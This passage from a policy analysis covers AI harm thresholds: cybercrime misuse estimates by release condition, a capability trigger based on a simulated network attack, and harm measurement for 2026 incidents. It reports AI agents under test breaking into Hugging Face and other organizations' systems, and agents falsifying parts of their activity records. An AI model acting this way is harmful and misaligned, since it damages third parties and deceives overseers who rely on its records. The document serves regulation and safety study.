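The exposure factor is 1 for public access, by definition. Anterola and colleagues set it at 2 for downloadable weights, because people can copy, retrain and build on them without restriction. For vetted customers, they use a different factor for each tier of attacker skill, from 0.001 for the least skilled to 0.09 for the most skilled, because an amateur criminal would rarely pass an identity check, whereas a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate company.

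| Release condition | Exposure factor | Extra harm per year | Extra harm if the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
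| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

To find how much exposure a $1 billion limit allows, they divide the limit by the harm under public access, which is $67.9 billion a year. The result is 1.47%, so a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. With a $100 billion baseline the allowed exposure would be 7.4%, and with a $1 trillion baseline it would be 0.74%.

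This comparison shows fairly well that one limit can apply to very different deployments. The model and the $1 billion limit stay the same in every row, and only the estimate changes with the release condition. By these figures, the model would be at about 68 times the limit on a public interface but about a third of the limit with vetted customers.

However, the figure for internal use is too reassuring because the calculation covers only harm from people misusing a model. It would count almost none of the harm from a model that broke into another company's systems during testing by its developer, as one of OpenAI's models did in 2026.

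### How much rests on assumptions

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the exposure factors and most of the other inputs, and that they cite no measurements for them. They also chose the numbers for the ten pathways so that the total came to $500 billion. The large share of harm from unskilled attackers is therefore also an assumption.

They say they are confident only that public access exceeds $1 billion. That conclusion could hold even with large errors in their estimates. If every other input stayed the same, the total would drop to $1 billion only if AI added about 1/68 as many attacks as they assume. For stolen accounts, that would mean 0.3% more attempts instead of 20%.

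The conclusion about vetted customers is much less certain. If the exposure factor for the least skilled attackers were 2.7% instead of 0.1%, the total for vetted customers would reach $1 billion even if the other tiers stayed the same. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth.

One way to test such inputs is to compare them with what criminals earn. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a small example in which ten gangs each make 200 attacks a year. If 6.4% of the attacks succeed and each success does $800,000 of harm, the total is about $102 million a year. At $165,000 in ransom per success, a ten-member gang would take in about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which the researchers considered plausible.

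Anterola and colleagues' baseline does worse on a similar check. It includes 100,000 successful ransomware attacks a year on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. At $165,000 each, the ransoms would total $16.5 billion, about 20 times the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis reported worldwide in 2024. Chainalysis may have missed many payments, and some victims refuse to pay, but a gap this large suggests that 100,000 attacks is too many or that the average ransom is much smaller than $165,000.

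Other choices make the estimate too low. The calculation applies a higher success rate only to the attacks that AI adds, so it leaves out any benefit AI gives to criminals who were already active. If they had the same success rate as the new attackers in the first three tiers, the extra harm would rise by $96.5 billion. The volume of attacks could also grow much faster than Anterola and colleagues assume if AI systems attack without waiting for people.

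On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the harm that companies can prevent by using AI to filter scams and repair software. To test how much this matters, Anterola and colleagues subtracted part of the harm in the first two tiers, where they think defensive AI is most mature.

| Share of harm in tiers 1 and 2 that defensive AI prevents | Extra harm under public access |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
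| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All of it | $18.25 billion |

The result also depends on using a world without AI as the baseline. If competitors have already released equally capable models, this baseline still attributes the full $67.9 billion to a new one, even though it might add almost nothing to the harm already possible. Koessler and colleagues left open which baseline to use. Counting only what each new release adds would encourage the "risk creep" described in the section on OpenAI and Anthropic.

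### A yearly total and a single incident

California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, but this calculation adds up a year of cybercrime worldwide. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the $1 billion as a rough reference point rather than a test of whether a model meets the legal threshold. They also use it to limit expected harm, which turns the law's magnitude threshold into a risk threshold.

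By their own numbers, the yearly total can be large even when the risk of a single disaster is small. Only attacks in the fifth tier do more than $1 billion of damage on average. Under public access, the model adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of that kind per year, or one every 380 years, with an expected cost of about $10 million a year. The other $67.9 billion or so in expected yearly damage comes from smaller attacks. A regulator who cared only about single disasters might therefore accept the public release, while one who cared about total harm would not.

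The figure of 380 years depends on averages, though. Attacks in the fourth tier average $500 million, and the model adds 0.35 of them a year. If a tenth of them did more than $1 billion of damage, AI would add a disaster above the line about once every 27 years. The baseline also seems far too high, since it implies seven attacks a year above $1 billion without any AI, including at least one that costs $10 billion.

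A risk model designed for rare disasters would suit the law better. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organization GovAI, takes this approach to programs that spread between computers and destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. It separately considers attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage, using evidence from past outbreaks and a pilot survey of security experts and forecasters.

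A yearly limit of $1 billion would be very strict, at 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline for existing cybercrime. The confidence interval around that baseline is $900 billion wide, so nobody could tell from cybercrime statistics a year after a release whether the model had exceeded the limit. GovAI's summary of the baseline research, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, leaves the right limit open and mentions a 10% increase, or $50 billion, as one possibility. Public access would still exceed that limit at $67.9 billion, but a public interface with safety filters would stay under it at $39.3 billion.

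### A trigger that one success satisfies

Anterola and colleagues also propose a capability threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It uses The Last Ones, a simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built the simulation and estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Under the proposal, a model needs stricter safeguards if its rate of completing the whole attack is "distinguishable from zero".

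Before starting, testers would fix the number of attempts, the supporting software and the amount of text the model can process. They would then calculate a confidence interval, the range of completion rates consistent with the results. The model would trigger the threshold if the lower end of the interval was above zero. Anterola and colleagues wanted this rule to keep the decision from depending on one lucky run.

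It doesn't do that. Their chosen method, called Clopper–Pearson, gives a lower bound above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. For one success in n attempts, the lower bound p of a 95% interval satisfies

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

The left side is the chance of at least one success. That chance is zero if p is zero, so p must be positive however large n is. For ten attempts, p is about 0.25%. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one completion".

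| Completions in ten attempts | Model with this result | Lower bound | Meets the proposed trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | No |
| 1 | Kimi K3 | 0.25% | Yes |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | Yes |
| 3 | Claude Mythos Preview, in AISI's April 2026 count | 6.7% | Yes |
| 6 | Claude Mythos Preview, in Anterola and colleagues' later figure | 26% | Yes |

One success shows that a model's completion rate is above zero, assuming the test worked properly, but not whether the model succeeds once in 50 attempts or most of the time. A model with a true rate of 2% would have an 18% chance of meeting the trigger in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100, so the result could depend more on the number of attempts than on the model. Fixing that number in advance prevents a company from stopping when it likes the result, but doesn't determine what the number should be.

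A stricter rule might require a lower bound above 5%, which would take three completions in ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues avoided such a figure because someone would have to defend it. They also point out that no model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first success was a real change. This is a reasonable argument for paying attention to a single success, but it makes the confidence interval unnecessary.

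The discrepancy between three completions and six changes the dollar estimate for Mythos Preview, but not whether the model meets the capability trigger. The estimate changes because Anterola and colleagues use the completion rate as the probability that AI-assisted attacks by the third tier succeed. With AISI's original count, the total under public access is $58.9 billion instead of $67.9 billion. A model that never completed the attack wouldn't meet the trigger, but its estimate would still be $49.9 billion, about 50 times the dollar limit, because the amounts for the first two tiers would stay the same.

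A real company is also harder to attack than the simulation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the American government's AI standards center, notes that The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to success that was built in deliberately. The model also starts with access to the network. A 60% completion rate in these conditions doesn't mean that 60% of real attacks would succeed. Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied the probabilities of separate stages and got 8.4%, about a seventh as high. Using 8.4% for the third tier would lower the total to about $52 billion.

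By July 2026, the trigger no longer applied to only one or two unusual models. UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it once. All five would meet the trigger. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for models that find new software flaws or attack well-defended targets on their own, but they don't give passing scores for those levels.

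Kimi K3 also shows why the release condition may matter more than the test score. Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model's weights. If Kimi K3 has the same effect on unskilled attackers as Mythos Preview, the formula gives $105.8 billion a year for its open release. A model that completed the attack seven times out of ten would add about $0.34 billion if its developer limited it to vetted customers. Kimi K3 is the weaker model, but its estimate is about 300 times as high because of the exposure factors.

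The factor of 2 for open weights is a guess, but there are good reasons to set it above 1. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer can't monitor or withdraw private copies of a model or ban their users, and that people can often remove the safeguards. It also found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Restricting a closed model may therefore delay some of the harm rather than prevent it, which an estimate for a single year can't show.

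The cost of reaching the fixed limit on text also varies by model. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could buy about 70 times as much processing with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and more processing generally improves results on this test.

### Biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues wanted to do the same calculation for biological weapons, with casualties instead of dollars, but concluded they couldn't give a number. Cybercrime happens often enough for researchers to compare an estimate with real losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is a guess about an event that has never happened. Experts can estimate all three, but they can't check those estimates against past attacks.

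Anterola and colleagues wanted a test that models haven't already mastered, that several organizations have confirmed, and that covers the whole process from planning to release. No existing test meets all three criteria. Models already do very well on some question-and-answer tests, but these tests mainly cover knowledge, and physical and practical obstacles may still stop an attacker.

In Anthropic's trials with experts, people with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 as the level of concern. But the trials were small, the results had no confidence intervals, and no outside group could repeat them. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful, possibly by chance or because it recognized the test.

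Anterola and colleagues suggest a future threshold based on how many times more likely a complete attack becomes with AI. They would count only help with the practical obstacles, and would require simulations to show a large enough increase even after allowing for uncertainty. They don't yet have the expert estimates this needs.

A ratio is an odd choice for a method that starts from expected harm, because it doesn't show how much risk AI adds. The ratio is 2 whether AI doubles a yearly chance of one in a million or one in 1,000, but the second adds a thousand times as much risk. Koessler and colleagues recommended measuring absolute increases in risk for this reason, and observed that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. If the baseline is unknown, though, a ratio may be all that anyone can estimate.

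### Evidence for a release claim

A company that says its vetted-access program reduces exposure to 1% of public access is making a claim that an auditor could test, at least in principle. Anterola and colleagues list the information that the auditor would need:

| Evidence | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Errors in customer identity checks | How many attackers get an account under a false identity |
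| Failures of monitoring | How often misuse goes unnoticed |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's refusals | How much dangerous help attackers can still get |
| Account thefts | How many attackers use a real customer's access |
| Security of the model's weights | How likely someone is to steal the model itself |
| Indirect purchases | How many attackers get access through front companies or other go-betweens |

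They combine this information in a second formula, which they apply to each tier of attacker:

s = A × C × T × D + L

A is the attackers' access, C is how much of the model's capability remains available to them, T is how much they can use it, D is how often the company fails to detect them, and L is leakage outside the normal safeguards, such as theft of the weights. Suppose A is 10%, C is 90%, T is 50%, D is 20% and L is 0.1%. Multiplying A, C, T and D gives 0.9%, and adding L gives an exposure factor of 1%, below the 1.5% limit. If L were 2%, however, the company would exceed the limit even with perfect identity checks and monitoring.

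Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a lot of testing. An auditor who wanted to be 95% confident that identity checks let through fewer than 0.1% of false applicants would have to submit about 3,000 false applications and see every one rejected. About 200 would be enough for a limit of 1.5%. Skilled attackers would also try harder than most test applicants, so the auditor would need separate tests for different kinds of attacker.

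Companies hold much of this information, and Anterola and colleagues note that some of it may not be public. No regulator currently has the power to demand it for a limit that applies to every company. California can penalize a developer that breaks its own framework, but not one that exceeds a shared limit. Anterola and colleagues think the EU's code of practice or a later version of California's law could eventually give regulators that power.

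## Whether recent incidents would have crossed the line

The dollar estimates in the last section depend on guesses about attackers and their access. Measuring harm ought to be easier after an incident, because investigators can add up the damage instead of forecasting it. Two sets of AI incidents in 2026 seem to have done too little damage to come near the thresholds, but they show who has the information needed to measure it. Two earlier software failures, which cost billions of dollars, show how much the total depends on what people choose to count.

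### What the breaches of July 2026 cost

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the main compromise to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its computing system, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the agents, reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

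Nobody has reported injuries, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of the loss. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe "limited monetary harm and no physical injury". Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. If that took 50 people 200 hours each at $150 an hour, it cost $1.5 million, or 0.15% of California's $1 billion threshold.

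Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a malicious software package that the model had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Anthropic gives no figure for the losses. The two organizations it had reached by publication hadn't noticed the breaches, so they presumably had no record of any loss.

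### Catastrophe, reportable incident or neither

None of these breaches was a catastrophe under any definition in earlier sections. The models carried out cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, which is the kind of conduct SB 53 lists, but the harm was far too small to qualify.

It is harder to tell whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable. Arnold and Llerena note that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under state law require actual harm, and conclude that none of the three applies. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They find it unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and are even more doubtful that the breach showed such a risk. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August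 that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

Some of the relevant evidence came out only afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which the nonprofit evaluator METR published on 26 August 2026, found that agents had falsified small parts of their activity records in about 7% of the transcripts METR checked. This strengthens the argument that the agents were deceptive, but it doesn't settle the question about catastrophic risk. A developer could need a full investigation to learn whether it had to report the incident, even though governments want reports partly to know what to investigate.

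The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a much broader definition. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition sets no minimum amount of harm. The OECD also defined an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope, which is close to EM-DAT's definition of a disaster.

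| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Breaches by Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's 50 people or $1 billion | Far below | Far below |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Far below | Far below |
| SB 53's "critical safety incident" | No, according to the state; arguable, according to Arnold and Llerena | No, according to Mission Local |
| The EU's "serious incident" | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, for the same reason |
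| The OECD's "AI incident" | Probably, as harm to property | Yes, according to the OECD's automated monitor |

The last assessment comes from the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a page in its online incident monitor. An AI system wrote the page's classification, which isn't an official OECD view. The classification lists economic and reputational harm to businesses but gives no amount.

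### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The incident is a good test of a $1 billion threshold because people agree on its cause and date but produced very different estimates of the loss. The update had nothing to do with AI, and as an honest mistake it wouldn't have matched SB 53's list of conduct.

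*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives the British loss estimate mentioned earlier and a figure of 8.5 million affected systems. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, estimated the insured losses. Delta Air Lines, which canceled about 7,000 flights, published its own figures.

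| Estimate | What it covers | Amount | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametrix, total | The 500 largest American companies except Microsoft | $5.4 billion | Yes |
| Parametrix, insured | The 10% to 20% of that loss covered by insurance | $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion | Probably not |
| CyberCube | Losses covered by cyber insurance | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion | Unclear |
| Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case | Britain alone | $2 billion or more | Yes |
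| Delta | One airline | About $0.55 billion | No |

None of these estimates measures property damage, which is what counts under SB 53. Delta lost about $380 million in revenue and had $170 million in extra costs, mainly for crews and customers' expenses. The computers stopped working but weren't physically damaged, and technicians could generally fix them by removing a bad file. If "damage to, or loss of, property" means things destroyed or stolen, the outage caused almost none.

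But a court might read the phrase more broadly. American liability insurance policies commonly define property damage to include the loss of use of an object that isn't physically damaged. With 8.5 million computers affected, an average loss of about $118 per computer would reach $1 billion. If a court valued a day without a computer at the cost of renting another one, perhaps $3, the total would be about $26 million. If it valued the day by the business the computer supported, the total would be in the billions. So the outage could be far below California's threshold or several times above it, depending on a definition the statute doesn't give.

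### NotPetya and the question of whose loss it was

NotPetya was malware that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world in June 2017, permanently scrambling the data on their computers. SB 53 would probably count some of this data loss as property damage, since the law covers intangible property. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. That is ten times the threshold in state law, but a twentieth of OpenAI's if "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion.

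Insured losses from NotPetya came to more than $3 billion, according to the insurance data firm Property Claim Services. Counting only insured losses therefore wouldn't change whether NotPetya crossed the line under state law, though it might for CrowdStrike.

Counting each victim's losses separately changes the result. The journalist Andy Greenberg compiled loss figures of about $870 million for the drug company Merck, $400 million for FedEx, $300 million for the shipping company Maersk and $188 million for the food company Mondelez. By these figures, no single company lost $1 billion. But Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers, so its loss alone might cross the threshold if calculated differently.

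If a United States regulator counted only American losses, the total would depend on what made a loss American. Merck, FedEx and Mondelez together lost about $1.46 billion, but FedEx's loss was at TNT Express, a Dutch company it had bought the year before. Without that loss, the total is about $1.06 billion. Merck and Mondelez also had computers abroad, so counting losses by where the damage happened, rather than by who owned the company, might well bring the total for these three below $1 billion. Counting losses worldwide avoids this problem, but a national regulator would then have to collect figures from companies that have no duty to provide them.

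Merck's insurers refused to pay much of its claim, arguing that the attack was an act of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. Nobody could have applied a threshold based on the insurers' final payments before then.

### Six measurements behind one verdict

Before applying a magnitude threshold to any of these events, someone would have to make six measurements or decisions about measurement.

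| What to establish | Who holds the data | Whether a reporting scheme collects it |
|---|---|---|
| Which events belong to one incident | The developer and the victims | Partly: EU reports include the chain of events |
| The period over which to count harm | Victims, insurers and hospitals | Partly: EU reports give start and end dates, but no scheme sets a period for counting losses |
| Deaths and serious injuries | Hospitals, coroners and statistical agencies | EU reports cover harm and victims; state reports may mention them |
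| Financial loss | Victims and their insurers | No scheme has a standard accounting method |
| The model's contribution | Mostly the developer | EU reports describe the model's involvement; state reports need only a short description |
| How to treat an uncertain total | Nobody yet, since it is a policy choice | No common rule |

Arnold and Llerena write that state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. The laws allow a fuller account, but nobody can demand one. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework that governments can adopt as a template, but it puts no duty on companies. Companies' own arrangements vary. The Future of Life Institute (2025) described formal incident response plans at OpenAI but found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

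#### The incident and its dates

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach covers events from 8 May, when unexpected behavior occurred during training, to the containment work in late July. The main compromise lasted three days. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier training incidents and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agents' activity caused an internal software service to fail on 4 July. Whether that failure counts depends on when the incident started and whether a developer's own losses count as harm.

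METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. It makes sense to treat this as one incident because the agents were working together against one company. If they had attacked 700 companies without communicating, the number of incidents would depend on whether we group harms by a shared plan or by a shared fault in the model, as with the 60 thefts in the section on California.

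Anthropic's breaches raise this problem on a small scale. The company counts three incidents, one for each test scenario. The OECD monitor has one entry for all three, and a count by test run would give six. Grouping harms by a common technical cause seems best for AI, because one fault can affect many unrelated users. But investigators would need to define the cause fairly narrowly, since a cause as broad as "a flaw in the model" could group together every failure the model ever has.

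The period for counting losses should be separate from the reporting deadline. Anthropic's earliest breaches happened in April, but the company didn't find them until 24 July, so the reporting deadline has to start at discovery. The loss count should start at the first harm, or the total might omit nearly three months of damage. A regulator could count losses for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and publish a provisional total in the meantime.

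#### Deaths, injuries and losses

Even deaths can be hard to count when an event kills people indirectly. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the official toll was 64 for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University then estimated that 2,975 more people had died than would have been expected without the storm. The official toll meets only California's threshold of 50, while the later estimate also meets the outside reviewers' threshold of 100 and OpenAI's "thousands".

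The heatwave blackout would have the same problem. A coroner might record heart failure as the cause of death without mentioning that the air conditioning had stopped. Some patients may also have become sicker because hospitals postponed treatment during the CrowdStrike outage, but tracing those cases would require medical records and a decision about how much delay counts. "Serious injury" needs a standard as well, such as a hospital stay longer than a day or a permanent disability. Comparing total deaths with the expected number works only for fairly large events, because 51 extra deaths in a country of millions can easily fall within ordinary variation.

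Financial losses need separate entries for destroyed property, stolen money, repair costs, lost business and money recovered later. Adding up every company's lost sales would overstate the loss to society, because an airline passenger may take a later flight and another company may sell the goods that a disabled factory couldn't deliver. Whether to count investigation costs is another choice, since they result from an attack but aren't property damage. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free API credits (prepaid use of AI models) to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

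Keeping the entries separate would let people apply different definitions to the same event. California could use the property figure and OpenAI could use the total economic loss, and neither would have to ask the victims again.

#### The model's part in the harm

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have applied a test of both harm and contribution using only its own data. Hugging Face could tell from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it didn't know which company's model was responsible. OpenAI had the agents' records but couldn't have known all of Hugging Face's costs.

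The AI's contribution was fairly clear in this case because the agents chose their own steps, and OpenAI's report attributes most of the activity to one internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be much less clear if an engineer had used a model to write part of a faulty update, a colleague had approved the update, and a third company had sent it to millions of computers. Anterola and colleagues' test, which subtracts the harm expected without AI, would require an estimate of how often the engineer makes such mistakes without a model.

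Finding out why a model behaved as it did takes even more access. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, independent investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. They might also need to retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behavior changes. Much of this is unnecessary for deciding whether an incident counts as catastrophic, because investigators can often show that a model caused harm without explaining its behavior.

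#### Totals that fall on both sides of a threshold

CyberCube's range of $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion for the CrowdStrike outage includes the $1 billion threshold. The outage would cross the threshold if the rule used the top of the range, but not if it used the midpoint of $0.95 billion.

The better choice probably depends on the consequence. A false alarm does little harm if the developer only has to send a report, so a regulator could require one whenever the top of a reasonable range exceeds the threshold. To impose a large penalty, the regulator should need evidence that the true figure is more likely than not to exceed the threshold, or perhaps even stronger evidence. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, SB 53 already lets a developer amend its first report when it learns more, so an early report doesn't have to contain a final total.

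### Why near misses need another measure

An estimate of Hugging Face's loss would cover the damage the agents did, but not the damage they could have done with the same access. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how an automated test was scored. Agents with the same access but a different aim might have done much more damage. One of METR's investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last such warning.

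A regulator could measure such events by their chance of becoming much worse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for reactors. When equipment fails, its analysts estimate the chance that the reactor's core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. They call the event a "precursor" if that chance is at least one in a million. Suppose an AI breach cost $1.5 million but had a one-in-1,000 chance of growing into a $10 billion loss. That chance adds $10 million in expected harm, more than six times the recorded cost.

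AI analysts don't have the detailed accident models and equipment records that make these estimates possible for reactors, so any such probability would be mostly expert judgment. They could still record simpler facts without predicting a catastrophe, such as the level of access an AI system reached, how many organizations it affected, and how long it operated before someone stopped it. A developer can also report how long it took to identify its system's involvement. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, nine days after the main compromise began.

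A developer that counts near misses can also calculate their rate, if it knows how many times the system ran. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. That figure comes from tests in a misconfigured environment and can't be applied to ordinary use, but a company could check whether the rate in its own tests was falling. It would learn very little from a list of catastrophes, because the list would usually be empty.

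The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, including near misses that hurt nobody. The Hugging Face breach was both an incident with limited harm and a near miss for a larger one, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. A report would need separate entries for the actual and potential harm, or the "incident" label could hide the potential harm, which is more important.

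The main counterargument is that a magnitude threshold was never meant to catch near misses. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Lowering the dollar threshold wouldn't help much. A $1 million threshold might include the Hugging Face breach, along with many ordinary hacks, but it would still miss an AI system that gained control of a power grid and did nothing with it.

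That is a good defense of the 50-person and $1 billion definition, but a weaker one of SB 53's reporting rules, most of which also depend on actual harm. A California Assembly analysis described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", and an event can be high-risk before it hurts anyone. The lower triggers in the July 2025 draft might well have covered this breach. Developers also send regular summaries of internal-use risk to Cal OES, the emergency office. A near miss might appear in those, but only if the developer had included it in an assessment.

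Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much an event teaches the government or the public about risk. They would include events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or reveal a failure of safety measures. This could produce many reports, so they suggest brief notices, periodic reporting and the option to combine similar cases. OpenAI has also asked for amendments to SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The state would then need a way to sort the reports, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, lists among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.
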